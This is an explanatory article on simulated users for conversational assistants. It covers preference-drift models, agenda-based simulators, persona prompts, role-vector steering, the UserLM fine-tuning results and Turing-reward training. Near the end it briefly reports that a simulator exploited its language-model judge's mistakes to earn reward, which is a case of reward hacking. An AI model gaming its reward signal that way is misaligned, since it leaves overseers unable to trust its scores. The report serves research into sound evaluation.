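# Language models as simulated users, compared with latent preference vectors

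## What does a preference vector leave out of a conversation?

A simulated user, or user simulator, is a program that produces the user's side of a conversation with an assistant. Engineers were building them in the 1990s to test spoken dialogue systems. Today the program is usually a large language model, trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next and instructed to reply as a particular person would. It stands in for real people, who are expensive to recruit and don't repeat a conversation exactly.

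Recommender systems, which pick films, songs or news for a person, use a much sparser model of the user. They represent each person as a latent preference vector, a short list of numbers inferred from clicks and ratings. This works well for ranking a catalogue. But the vector only describes which items a person likes, so it leaves out what they believe, what they are trying to do and whom they trust, all of which a conversation with an assistant can change.

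### The vector and its drift

Call the person's vector p and give each item a vector v with the same number of entries. If the items are films, one entry might stand for comedy and another for violence; the entry in v measures how much of it the film has, and the entry in p how much the person cares for it. The predicted liking is the inner product p·v: multiply the matching entries and add up the results. Nobody observes p directly, hence "latent". When the item vectors are known, linear regression on a person's ratings yields p. When they are not, a method called matrix factorisation recovers both sets of vectors from many people's ratings of many items. (Some language-model assistants also learn a vector for each user.)

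Both methods treat p as fixed. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, let it move. They give every vector length 1, so that only its direction matters, and after each recommendation they update the person by the rule

new p = (p + η(p·v)v) / ‖p + η(p·v)v‖

where η (eta) sets how impressionable the person is and the double bars denote length. Take p = (0.6, 0.8), v = (1, 0) and η = 0.5. The predicted liking is 0.6, so the rule adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the first entry and gives (0.9, 0.8). That vector has length 1.20, and dividing by it gives a new p of about (0.75, 0.66). Merely consuming the item has raised the person's liking for it from 0.6 to 0.75. A second showing raises it to 0.86, and after the fifth it stands above 0.98.

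An item the person dislikes has a negative p·v, so the same rule pushes p away from it. Replacing v with −v leaves the update unchanged because the two minus signs cancel. In this model, showing people the opposite of what they like therefore hardens their taste as much as showing them what they like.

This rule is simple enough for Dean and Morgenstern to prove how preferences change. When a recommender shows one item repeatedly, p converges to v if the initial liking was positive, and to −v if it was negative. They also bound the regret, which is the gap between perfect and actual liking, summed over all rounds. In the worked example it never exceeds 3.2, however many rounds follow. A recommender designed only to get high ratings therefore needs almost no information about a person. Any item with positive initial liking will do, because the person comes to like it more. Dean and Morgenstern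 also prove that a well-chosen random mix of items can roughly preserve people's original preferences if the catalogue is varied enough and people become less impressionable with time. They give conditions under which ratings determine the starting p, although every rating follows a recommendation that may have changed p. They leave a usable estimator for noisy ratings to future work.

The model has the advantages that it needs only a few parameters, can be fitted from clicks alone, and has long-run behaviour that can be proved. But its drift rule is an assumption, which Dean and Morgenstern adapted from theoretical work on opinion polarisation, and a different assumption leads to different predictions. For example, *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) starts from the psychological premise that people left alone tend to return to a baseline opinion, so users in its model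 manage their own drift by consuming less of what the platform recommends.

### Three changes in one conversation

Suppose a woman who loves camping asks an assistant to help her choose a tent for crossing a mountain pass in May. The assistant mentions that snow usually covers the pass until June. She didn't know this, so she gives up on camping and asks for a mountain hut instead. The assistant names one and says it opens in April. She looks it up, finds it opens in mid-June, and from then on asks for a source for every claim.

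A recommender that updates her preference vector p from her clicks would turn it away from camping, because she has stopped looking at tents. That would be a mistake, since she would still take the tent in August. She stopped looking because a belief changed: her probability that the pass is under snow in May rose from, say, 0.1 to 0.9. That belief affects her boots and travel dates as much as her choice of shelter. The product p·v cannot represent a proposition that might be true or false.

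The vector handles the abandoned goal slightly better. A designer could fit a separate, short-lived vector to each session. This would capture the switch from tents to huts, but not that she wants one hut for one weekend and will stop looking once she has it.

Trust fits a preference vector worst of all. Her distrust lowers her response to anything the assistant proposes. But p has length 1, so lowering her preference in one direction raises it in another. If the vector could shrink, her dislikes would fade along with her likes, and she would seem indifferent to accommodation when she is wary of the assistant. The model needs a separate variable for her trust in the source of the advice. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026), a study of sales conversations at a Chinese matchmaking service, includes a "blocker" in its labels for a customer's state, with trust as a separate entry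 from price and timing. A customer who doubts the seller and one who finds the service too expensive may both decline, but they need different replies.

A designer could add entries for belief, goal and trust to the vector, since numbers can encode all of them, but the new entries would need their own rules. Beliefs should change with evidence, goals should end when the person reaches or abandons them, and trust should fall after an error and then determine how much the next claim changes a belief. The inner product and the drift rule provide none of these rules.

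### A distribution over the next message

Simulated users begin from a more general definition. For Balog and Zhai (2024), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, a simulator is a function from a current state to an action, where the state comprises the task, the system, information about the user and the history of the interaction so far. A preference vector with a rule for clicking would qualify, with clicks as its only actions. In a conversation the action is a message, and the usual formulation replaces the single output with a probability for every possible one:

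P(next message | persona, intent, history)

The persona describes who the person is, the intent describes what they want from this conversation, and the history is everything both sides have written. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) expresses the probability of a conversation as a product over turns, with one factor per turn for the user's message and one for the assistant's reply. Every factor depends on all that came before, so a different reply at turn two changes the probabilities of all later messages. A log of old conversations cannot show how its users would have answered a new assistant, whereas a simulator can produce an answer, though it may be wrong.

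A simulated user also serves as the assistant's environment. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well, an agent acts and a transition function determines what situation it faces next. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, point out that for a conversational assistant the transition function is the user, whose reaction to each reply determines the next situation. The simulator is given the user's intent, which the assistant has to infer from the transcript alone, as it would with a real person. Suh and colleagues argue that a language model playing a user tends to be nearly deterministic, reacting in almost the same way whenever the situation is the same, while people rephrase confusingly, skip steps and lose patience.

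A simulator's description of a user is in one sense enormously high-dimensional, since a message of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10^94 forms, and the simulator assigns a probability to each. But that figure doesn't measure how many different states of mind lie behind the messages. "Not now", "maybe another time" and "I'll think about it" can all come from the same polite refusal. Different states of mind can also produce the same message. Naous and colleagues observe that a user who notices that an answer is incomplete may simply reword the request without complaining. They had a language model annotate 238,636 user turns from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. It labelled 85% of the reactions as neutral, 14% as criticism and just over 1% as praise. An annotator can only guess from the log what the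 users who reacted neutrally thought of the answers, which is one reason why some simulators now generate a stated judgement before each message.

*More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) gives direct evidence that varied wording can conceal uniform opinion. Yao put 100 open-ended questions to seven chat models, reduced the answers to single statements of opinion and measured how far apart these lay. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choice more random, had a negligible effect on the spread. Telling the model its occupation in one sentence increased the spread about two and a half times as much as the best simple trick did. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location to the occupation did not reliably help, and on some models it narrowed the spread. Yao did not measure whether each opinion turns up as often as it does among people, so even a wide spread would not show that the models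 match people's opinions.

*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) averaged a model's internal activations for each persona and measured the distance between personas. In one large model, the mean distance fell from 14.38 for personas consisting of age and gender to 5.90 for the most detailed personas. Distance between activations is an indirect measure of difference in behaviour, but the paper also found that groups who disagree strongly in real surveys often gave similar answers when simulated as personas. In *PRISM-X* (2026), simulated users also differed from one another less than real users did. A language model that can write a vast range of messages may therefore still simulate only a narrow range of users.

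### What simulated users are for, and when they are good enough

How much this matters depends on what the simulated user is for. The oldest purpose is testing. Balog and Zhai explain that evaluators can repeat a test exactly with a fixed test collection, but they need live participants to test interaction, and those studies cannot be repeated exactly. Simulated users allow both interaction and exact repetition. For testing, they may only need to rank competing assistants in the same order as real users would.

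Training requires more from simulated users because the assistant adapts to them over many conversations and learns whatever earns reward from them. If they never lose patience, the assistant gets no practice with people who do. Suh and colleagues describe this danger as overfitting to a narrow range of the conversations real people would have.

A third purpose is to predict how talking with an assistant influences a person. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked participants to rate their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100 before a conversation with a persuasive language model, after each of its messages, and again at the end. These ratings form a belief trajectory, which contains more information than its endpoints. Someone whose ratings go 40, 70, 60, 55 and someone whose ratings go 40, 45, 50, 55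 have both moved by 15 points, but the first was quickly persuaded and then partly changed their mind. A simulated user that reproduces only the 15-point change would be a poor guide to which message persuaded the person.

Fidelity, or how closely simulated users match real ones, has also meant several things. The least demanding standard is that the simulator's messages be plausible. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), the simulator's task is to write a reply that a given user could plausibly have written, using a sample of that user's earlier messages and a persona summarised from them. Chen objects that a simulator may sound human without deciding as a human would. If the real customer was about to leave, for example, a simulated customer who asks about the price is an error, however fluent and natural the question.

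A stricter standard is that a set of simulated users should vary in the same ways and proportions as real users. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, had a language model describe how the user behaved in each of thousands of conversations, clustered the descriptions, and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each cluster. On coding tasks, the divergence between two sets of real users was 0.028, where 0 means identical, while the best of 24 simulators scored 0.246. When they compared the raw text instead, every simulator looked close to real users because the conversations shared topics and vocabulary.

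A simulator can match a population exactly and still be wrong about every individual. If half of all customers warm to a proposal and half cool to it, a simulator that swaps the two groups still gets the proportions right. *UserArena* (2026), a benchmark for simulated shoppers, partly guards against this by comparing real and simulated behaviour within groups of users with similar shopping histories. The most demanding standard is that each simulated user changes over the conversation as the particular person would. *TRACER* (2026) comes close to this by defining its target as the distribution of whole human trajectories for a given user profile, including an intent score that can rise, fall or stay level from turn to turn.

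This last standard is difficult to check because each person held only one conversation, with one assistant. If the simulated user talks to a different assistant, the log no longer shows how the real person would have replied. Chen avoids the problem by giving the simulator the real conversation up to some point and comparing only the next turn. This keeps the histories identical but cannot reveal errors that build up when the simulator runs freely. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, let the simulator run freely and check whether it keeps the original user's goal, constraints and manner.

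They also tested evaluation methods by planting ten faults in simulated users, such as a changed goal or a readiness to approve broken work. The methods of three earlier studies each caught only five or six of the faults, and their own population-level measures could miss a user who was pursuing the wrong goal. Of six simulators, the one that best reproduced a reference ranking of assistants was not the one that stayed closest to real users.

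## How did agenda-based simulators represent a user?

An agenda-based simulator represents a user as a goal and a stack of things still to say. Before language models replaced these simulators, developers usually used them to train assistants for narrow tasks, such as finding a restaurant. The goal was an explicit list that developers could read at any turn, so the simulator could not drift towards a different goal unnoticed.

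### Why engineers needed simulated callers

The earliest statistical simulators gave the user no goal. In 1997 Eckert and colleagues built one that chose the user's next move from the system's last move alone, using frequencies counted in recorded conversations. The simulated user might ask for a cheap restaurant and, two turns later, an expensive one. As Balog and Zhai recount, Levin and colleagues (2000) allowed only sensible pairs of moves, such as an answer after a question. But the user could still keep changing its answer, so the conversation might never end. Pietquin (2004) added an explicit goal and a count of how often the user had stated each detail. Once a count passed a threshold, the user could give up.

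In *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (2007), Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues were building a spoken tourist-information system. They wanted it to learn its policy, the rule for choosing what to say next, by reinforcement learning. They estimated that this takes around 10,000 conversations, but recorded collections usually held about 1,000, and there were none for a system that did not exist yet. A hidden person could play the system to collect conversations, but callers may then talk as they do to people. So the team wrote a simulated user simple enough to run without any data, and set its probabilities by hand.

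The system earned 20 points for completing the task and lost one point per turn. Over 60,000 simulated conversations, its average score levelled off at about 14, the score for completing the task in six turns. Then 40 people held 160 conversations with it, looking for bars, hotels and restaurants in a fictitious town. It recommended a correct venue in 145 of them, although the speech recogniser made about 30 errors per 100 words. A system that works for real people can therefore be trained with a crude simulated user, at least on a task this narrow. The experiment included no other policy for comparison, so it doesn't show how much a more realistic simulated user would have helped.

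### The goal and the stack

The simulator deals in dialogue acts rather than words. A dialogue act is a label for what a message does, with the details in brackets: inform(drinks = beer) states a wish, and request(phone) asks for a number. Schatzmann and colleagues write the state of the user as

S = (A, G), with G = (C, R)

where A is the agenda and G the goal. The goal consists of constraints C, which the venue must satisfy, and requests R, the pieces of information the user wants, which start out blank. The agenda is a stack, a list that the program adds to and takes from only at the top. At the start the program draws a random goal from the system's database. It then turns each constraint into an inform act and each request into a request act, and puts bye() at the bottom.

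To speak, the simulator draws a small number n and pops (removes) the top n acts, which together make up the user's message. A larger n means a user who takes more initiative. When the system replies, the simulator first updates the goal and then the agenda:

P(new goal, new agenda | reply) = P(new goal | old goal, reply) × P(new agenda | old agenda, new goal, reply)

The agenda update pushes one act onto the stack for each item in the system's reply. For example, it may push an answer to a question or a correction of a misunderstanding. A clean-up step then deletes duplicates and any request the system has already answered.

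### A bar search in three turns

Schatzmann and colleagues illustrate this with a caller who wants a central bar that serves beer, and who needs its name, address and phone number. The table shows the stack just before each of the caller's first three messages.

| Position | Before message 1 | Before message 2 | Before message 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | inform(type = bar) | negate(drinks = beer) | affirm() |
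| 2 | inform(drinks = beer) | inform(price = cheap) | inform(price = cheap) |
| 3 | inform(area = central) | inform(area = central) | inform(area = central) |
| 4 | request(name) | request(name) | request(name) |
| 5 | request(address) | request(address) | request(address) |
| 6 | request(phone) | request(phone) | request(phone) |
| Bottom | bye() | bye() | bye() |

For the first message, the simulator pops two acts off the stack, so the caller asks for a bar serving beer. The system misunderstands, proposes a wine bar and asks about the price range. Because wine conflicts with a constraint, the simulator pushes negate(drinks = beer), meaning "no, beer". The question about price changes the goal, so the simulator adds price = cheap to the constraints and pushes the matching inform act.

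The second message contains only the correction. The stack serves as a simple memory, holding the answer about price for later. When the system checks that the caller wants a bar serving beer, the simulator pushes affirm(). It then pops three acts for the third message: yes, something cheap, in the centre. The system offers Murphy's on Main Square. The simulator copies the name and address into the goal and deletes the two requests they answer, leaving only request(phone) and bye().

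The simulated caller had no budget until the system asked about one. Setting a budget in response is the closest the simulator comes to forming a preference during a conversation.

### Hand-written rules or learned probabilities?

*State of the Art of User Simulation approaches for conversational information retrieval* (Erbacher, Soulier and Denoyer, 2022) presents the agenda as a way to build "rule based" simulators. Balog and Zhai call this label a common mistake. They see the agenda as a probabilistic framework whose probabilities a designer can set by expert judgement or learn from data.

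The probabilities are hard to learn because a transcript shows what callers said but not what was on their stack. Even with one push per item, a full model of which act to push would need about 10^13 parameters. In *Statistical User Simulation with a Hidden Agenda*, Schatzmann, Thomson and Young reduced this to 400 by grouping the situations into 20 types and the pushes into 20. Their program starts with arbitrary probabilities. It works out which sequences of stacks could have produced each recorded conversation and how likely each sequence is, re-estimates the probabilities from these, and repeats. A goal with three constraints and three requests has 36 possible starting stacks, since the caller may rank each set of three in six ways. The program discards every stack whose top acts don't match what the caller said.

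They fitted the simulator to the 160 conversations from the earlier test. With the same system, real callers averaged 3.30 turns, the fitted simulator 3.38 and the hand-set one 4.04. This is a lenient test, because the real callers came from the same conversations used for fitting, and two simulators can average the same number of turns but behave quite differently. Keizer, Gasic and colleagues later did something similar in *Parameter estimation for agenda-based user simulation*, using data from real users to estimate the probabilities at a set of random decision points.

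Balog and Zhai are right about the framework, but Schatzmann and colleagues set the original simulator's probabilities by hand. Their fitted version learned from data what a caller says next, but not how a caller comes to want something. It still updated the goal by two fixed rules: it filled in a request when the system supplied a suitable answer, and added a constraint when the system asked for one.

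### Adding tastes to the agenda

Zhang and Balog (2020), in *Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems via User Simulation*, combined an agenda with a preference model. They did so because someone who wants a film recommendation often can't list their requirements in advance, as a caller looking for a beer bar can, and instead answers questions based on their tastes.

Their program picks a real person from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, and samples eight films that the person rated. It converts each rating to a number between −1 and 1, and scores each genre by averaging the converted ratings of its films. If three comedies have converted ratings of 1, 1 and −1, comedy scores 0.33. The simulated user answers questions about films and genres from these numbers, so it doesn't contradict itself. A simpler version, used for comparison, keeps the list of films but answers at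 random, with equal odds of yes and no, when asked whether it liked one.

The genre scores resemble a preference vector whose entries have names. They determine what the simulated user says about a film, and the agenda determines when it states a need, refines it, asks for similar films or ends the conversation. After each reply, the simulator checks whether the system made a suitable move, such as answering an inquiry with a list or a question. If so, the simulator goes on to the next act; otherwise, it pushes a replacement with the same purpose onto the agenda. Unlike the vector in Dean and Morgenstern's model, the scores never drift, so recommendations don't change the simulated user's tastes.

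Zhang and Balog tested three movie recommenders with real and simulated users. Every version of the simulator produced the same ranking as real users on a reward that favoured short conversations. The version with genre scores swapped the top two recommenders on the share of turns with an appropriate response, but those two were only three percentage points apart with real users. Three systems can be ranked in only six ways, so a random ranking would match that of real users one time in six.

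Consistent tastes also made the length of the conversations less realistic. With genre scores, the simulator stopped as soon as the recommender offered a film that matched its preferences. These conversations averaged 6 to 11 turns, depending on the recommender, compared with 9 to 20 for real users.

In a separate test, judges saw a real and a simulated conversation side by side and had to pick the human. They picked the simulated user in 36% of 225 judgements and the real one in 41%, and could not decide in the rest. Erbacher and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that agenda-based simulators can be particularly realistic. However, Zhang and Balog had deliberately put typos into some of the sentence templates, and some judges mentioned typos when explaining their choice, so the figures may partly reflect how human the spelling looked.

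### What could change, and what had no place

The pending acts change at every turn, and the system's answers fill in the blank requests. The constraints change much less. The simulator can add one, as with the budget, or give an existing one a different value, including "don't care". These changes depend on simple yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the system has reported that its database has no match. For example, if the system reports that no central bar serves beer, the caller may stop insisting on the centre.

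Such a simulator could not represent the hiker who gave up her tent for a mountain hut. Her constraint would be shelter = tent, and the news about snow is neither a question about a constraint nor a report that the shop has no tents. The simulator has no entry for whether the pass is under snow, so it has no belief that the news could change, and it would keep asking for a tent.

The simulator can't be persuaded, for the same reason. If the system recommends wine to a caller whose goal specifies beer, the simulator pushes a correction onto its agenda, however good the case for wine. It doesn't represent trust either. After the mistake about the wine bar, the caller still accepts the address of Murphy's without hesitation. Pietquin's threshold comes closest to representing trust, but it tracks how often the user has had to repeat a detail, and a user can lose patience with a system while still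 believing what it tells them.

These gaps mattered little for a system that looked up bars, because it did not need to argue with its callers. Developers could read the stack to see why the simulated caller said something, and they could change one probability, rerun the same goals and see the effect. Because the goal was known, a program could score success automatically by checking whether the recommended venue met every constraint.

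The stack also helps early in training, when the system still acts at random. A simulator trained only on sensible conversations has no examples of such behaviour, but Schatzmann and colleagues point out that the stack always provides something relevant to say next.

### What replaced the agenda

This control requires someone to know the task well enough to list its acts and decide how the user reacts to each. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) gives this requirement as the reason researchers turned to neural networks that learn a user's behaviour from data.

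El Asri, He and Suleman (2016), in *A Sequence-to-Sequence Model for User Simulation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, kept the random goal but dropped the stack. At each turn, one network compresses the whole conversation into a list of numbers, and a second network uses it to produce the user's next acts. They measured how well each simulator predicted what real callers did next, using an F-score, which is 1 when the simulator predicts every act and adds no wrong ones. On conversations with a system absent from the training data, their model scored 0.27, an agenda-based simulator 0.18 and a model given only the system's last move 0.09. Their model was still far from predicting individual callers. For instance, it had learned that people tend to mention the type of food first, but it did so in 48% of cases, compared with 72% for real callers.

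Later neural networks wrote the user's sentences directly, and large language models then did so with only a prompt. In late 2025, Bernard and Balog reported in *UserSimCRS v2* that research had shifted decisively to simulators based on language models and that the agenda was becoming outdated. Their toolkit for testing recommenders still includes an agenda-based simulator, but it uses a language model to interpret the system's messages and write the user's. In *ARGUS*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reintroduced the agenda's stack to keep a language model from forgetting its goals.

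## How is a language model made to act as a user?

A language model can write a plausible message on almost any subject, so designers no longer have to list the acts a user may perform. But companies train most language models to be assistants, which answer questions, whereas a simulated user has to ask them. Designers have tried to overcome this with methods that use anywhere from no human data to hundreds of thousands of real conversations.

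### Prompts, personas and borrowed openings

The cheapest method is a prompt. This invented one describes the hiker who wants to cross a mountain pass:

> You are a person asking an AI assistant for help. You want to cross a mountain pass in May and need somewhere to sleep. You are 34, love camping, write short messages and distrust advice without a source. Don't give every detail at once. Reply with your next message only, or with END if you have what you need.

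The first sentence gives the role, and the second gives the intent. The description of her age, tastes and manner is the persona, which makes this a persona-conditioned simulator. The last two sentences try to suppress an assistant's habits. Real prompts do this too. For example, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, tell the model that users make typos and are lazy because typing takes effort, and warn it not to overdo this.

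At each turn, the program sends the model this prompt and the conversation so far, and the model writes the next message. The method doesn't optimise anything. The model's parameters and the prompt both stay the same, so if the hiker has lost trust in the assistant by the fifth turn, the model has to infer that from the transcript.

Prompted models are bad at ending conversations, so Bernard and Balog offer a version of their simulator with two prompts. The model uses the first prompt only to predict whether the user would continue. If so, it writes the user's next message with the second prompt.

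A persona can be generic or specific to one person. *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a persona made of listed attributes from an individual represented by their own chat history. Suh and colleagues use generic personas, drawing a trait such as impatience at random for each conversation.

A specific profile can make a simulated user much more like the real one. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) had the mid-sized model Qwen 3.5 9B play students in maths tutoring. A language-model judge rated each simulated conversation's similarity to the real student's on a scale from 1 to 5. The model scored 2.57 when the prompt only asked it to act as a confused student and to reason before replying. Adding a profile of that student's writing, way of interacting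 and knowledge raised the score to 3.43. Similarity in writing rose from 2.10 to 3.26, but similarity in interaction rose only from 3.03 to 3.61. A profile therefore seems to help a model imitate how a student writes more than how the student works through a problem.

Another option is to take the opening message from a real user and let the model write the rest, as Suh and colleagues do with openings from WildChat. Openings are a sensible place to use human data because prompted models differ most from people there. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, found that real users conveyed 56% of what they wanted in their first message, while two prompted assistants conveyed 70% to 77%. However, real openings exist only for requests that someone has already made, and an assistant-trained model still writes every later message.

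### Why assistant training gets in the way

In one of Naous and colleagues' tests, a simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. A person who needed help would have no answer to give, but when GPT-4o played the user, it tried to answer in 61% of 2,000 cases. In those cases it had reverted to acting as an assistant, although its prompt told it to act as a user.

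Jeong and colleagues looked for this tendency inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents each token by a long list of numbers, called an activation. They took 720 real conversations, 30 from each of 24 categories such as programming or health, and had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on each conversation twice, once as the user and once as the assistant. They recorded the activation at the first token of each reflection and averaged the difference:

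v = average of (h_user − h_assistant)

Both reflections concern the same conversation, so its topic largely cancels out in the subtraction. What remains is a direction, v, that separates the user role from the assistant role. They could then push the model towards the user role while it wrote, by replacing each activation h at one layer with

h + α‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Adding a vector to a model's activation is called steering, and it needs no further training. With α = 0.3, the added vector is 30% as long as the activation.

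They also extracted directions for 20 traits typical of assistants. Most pointed away from the user direction, most strongly for "accommodating", "rational" and "cooperative". The angles were modest, though, and a few traits, including "patient" and "deferential", pointed towards it.

Steering improved the writing most. Thirty people rated simulated requests from 1 to 5 for how short, informal and light on detail they were. The average rating rose from 2.23 without steering to 3.77 at α = 0.3. A request for help with flat-pack furniture, for instance, went from a list of instructions to a greeting and two short sentences. The requests became shorter partly because they repeated the wording of the goal, which happened more often as α increased.

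Behaviour over a whole conversation improved much less. In the maths tutoring test, with no student profile in the prompt, steering at α = 0.3 raised overall similarity to real students from 2.61 to 2.73. All of the gain came from writing style. The table shows how often the students' messages expressed each of four behaviours.

| Behaviour | Real students | Simulated, no steering | Simulated, α = 0.3 |
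|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| Misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| Clarifying question | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

Steering brought the simulated students' rate of misunderstandings close to that of real students, but it exaggerated their doubt and mistakes. It had little effect on clarifying questions, which they asked about twice as often as real students.

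Steering also made the simulated user more likely to quit too early. Jeong and colleagues gave the model 735 real conversations of eight turns and asked it after each turn whether the user would now leave. Without steering, it predicted a departure before the last turn in 48% of conversations. Steering at α = 0.3 raised this to 67%. In about 15% of conversations, it predicted that the user would leave after the first turn. It never picked the right turn in more than 6% of conversations.

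Strong steering also reduced the differences between individuals. When the prompt included a profile of the student's writing style, steering at α = 0.3 lowered overall similarity from 3.49 to 3.20. A single direction for "user" pushes every simulated person the same way, including those whose profiles describe them as careful or confident.

The direction shows that a model represents the two roles differently and that the difference affects what it writes. Jeong and colleagues did not compare the model with a version that had no assistant training, so the direction can't show that this training caused the bias. Naous and colleagues did make that comparison when they trained a simulator on real users' messages.

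### Fine-tuning on the user's side of the conversation

Companies make assistants by training a language model to write the assistant's half of a conversation. Naous and colleagues instead trained a model, UserLM, to write the user's half. UserLM is a fine-tuned simulator, meaning that training adjusted its parameters to fit what real users wrote.

UserLM was trained on 343,951 English conversations from WildChat. The initial set had 478,498 conversations, 81,196 of which came from a single prompt template, and removing near-duplicates left 384,336. Each person's conversations went entirely into either the training or the test data, so that UserLM could not score well by memorising someone's habits.

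GPT-4o then summarised the intent of each conversation in one sentence, such as getting recommendations for places to see in Algeria. The simulator cannot be steered towards a task without an intent, but it would merely repeat a complete one, so the summaries deliberately omit details.

A conversation with three user messages yields four training examples. In the first, the model receives the intent and must produce the opening message. In the next two, it also receives the conversation so far and must produce the user's next message. In the fourth, it receives the intent and the whole conversation and must produce an end-of-conversation marker. *ChatBench* (2025) had used much the same scheme to simulate people answering test questions with an assistant's help, but in its last example the model had to produce the answer the person chose.

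Training raises the probability of each token the real user wrote:

maximise the sum of log P(real token | intent, conversation so far, earlier tokens of the message)

Such models are usually tested by their perplexity on messages outside the training data. A model that spread its probability evenly over seven possible next tokens would have a perplexity of 7. PRISM is a separate collection of conversations between people and language models. On it, UserLM-8b, the version with 8 billion parameters, had a perplexity of 7.4 when given the intent, compared with 20.8 for the best model without this training.

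Naous and colleagues added six tests of behaviour. A higher score is better in every row of the table except the second. They had no human figures for three rows.

| Test | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of opening messages | 66.1 | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Words shared with the stated intent (%) | 9.7 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Ending when the real user did (F-score × 100) | 15.3 | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
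| AI detector's confidence in a human author (%) | 0.0 | 3.3 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Staying in the user's role (%) | 80.2 | 38.9 | 94.0 | – |
| Keeping to the original intent (%) | 88.7 | 71.0 | 94.7 | – |

UserLM-8b comes close to people in the first, second and fourth rows. The last row is harder to interpret because it has no human figure. In that test a user asks, for example, who sang a certain song, and the assistant suggests exploring unusual instruments instead. UserLM-8b almost always repeated the question. That is useful in a simulator that has a task to perform, but we don't know whether real users are as persistent.

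Earlier simulators had also been fine-tuned on chat logs. *Know You First and Be You Better* (2025) names two, PlatoLM and Parrot, and introduces a third, USP. In Naous and colleagues' tests, USP stayed in role and kept to its intent slightly better than UserLM-8b, but was much worse at ending conversations, with a score of 21.

UserLM-8b was trained once from a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and once from the assistant version of the same model. Both versions were trained on the same user data, drawn from more than 300,000 real conversations, but this did not remove the effects of assistant training on the writing. The assistant-based version's messages shared three times as many words with its intent, and the AI detector's confidence that a person had written them was 57%, compared with 80% for the version trained from the base model. The assistant-based version kept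 to its role and intent slightly better.

Gul and colleagues later fine-tuned an assistant model on WildChat conversations with at least two user messages, and in their tests it sounded more natural than UserLM-8b. This result doesn't overturn the earlier finding, because the two simulators differed in their data as well as their starting models, but an assistant model can evidently be a workable starting point.

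### Do better assistants make better simulated users?

Naous and colleagues' results support their more cautious claim that stronger assistants are not necessarily better simulators, rather than their abstract's claim that better assistants yield worse ones. GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o mini at ending conversations, staying in role and keeping to its intent, but better on the other three tests. UserLM, by contrast, improved on all six when they increased its size from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters.

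Among newer models too, a more capable assistant is not necessarily a more convincing simulated user. Gul and colleagues prompted six assistants to play users and measured how often their conversations passed at least one of three detectors. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, at 10%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 2% of the time, about the same as the small and far less capable Llama 3.1 8B. Gul and colleagues' fine-tuned simulators mostly passed 40% to 70% of the time.

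If simulated users are too cooperative, tests with them will overstate how well assistants perform. To measure this effect, Naous and colleagues ran ten conversations with each simulator on each of 65 maths and programming tasks, with GPT-4o as the assistant. The assistant solved the task in 74.6% of conversations when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and in 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues conclude that more realistic users expose weaknesses in the assistant.

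The breakdown by task suggests that part of the drop also came from UserLM-8b leaving out facts the assistant needed. Success on programming tasks fell only from 70% to 63%, but on maths it fell from 85% to 46%. In maths, the GPT-4o user conveyed 97% of the facts in each problem and UserLM-8b only 77%, although every fact was needed to solve the problem. Real users leave things out too, but none attempted these tasks, so the experiment can't show whether they would have omitted as much. Naous and colleagues also discarded any UserLM-8b message longer than 25 words, because long messages tended to reveal the whole problem at once.

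### A reward for passing as the real user

Fine-tuning treats the message a person sent as the only correct one, even though the same person might have sent many others. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* therefore uses reinforcement learning to reward any message that could pass as that person's. The title refers to the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge can't tell its replies from a human's.

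This method needs more data about each individual. At each turn, the model receives two to four of the person's earlier conversations, a persona that another model wrote from them, and the current conversation. For Reddit users, earlier threads replace the earlier conversations. The persona covers traits such as verbal quirks and usual message length. The model reasons privately in writing, then writes the message.

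Training starts with ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. For each real message in a further set of data, the model then writes four candidates. A much larger language model acts as judge, comparing each candidate with the real message and giving it a score s from 1, if the real message seems more likely to be the human one, to 7, if the candidate does. The reward is

r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

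Suppose the four candidates score 2, 3, 5 and 7. Their rewards are 0.17, 0.33, 0.67 and 0.67, with a mean of 0.46. The 7 gets the same reward as the 5 because of the cap. Training makes the candidates above the mean more likely and those below it less likely. In early experiments, the model had learned to write messages that the judge scored as more human than people's own, which meant it was exploiting the judge's mistakes. A separate penalty discourages messages much longer or shorter than the real one.

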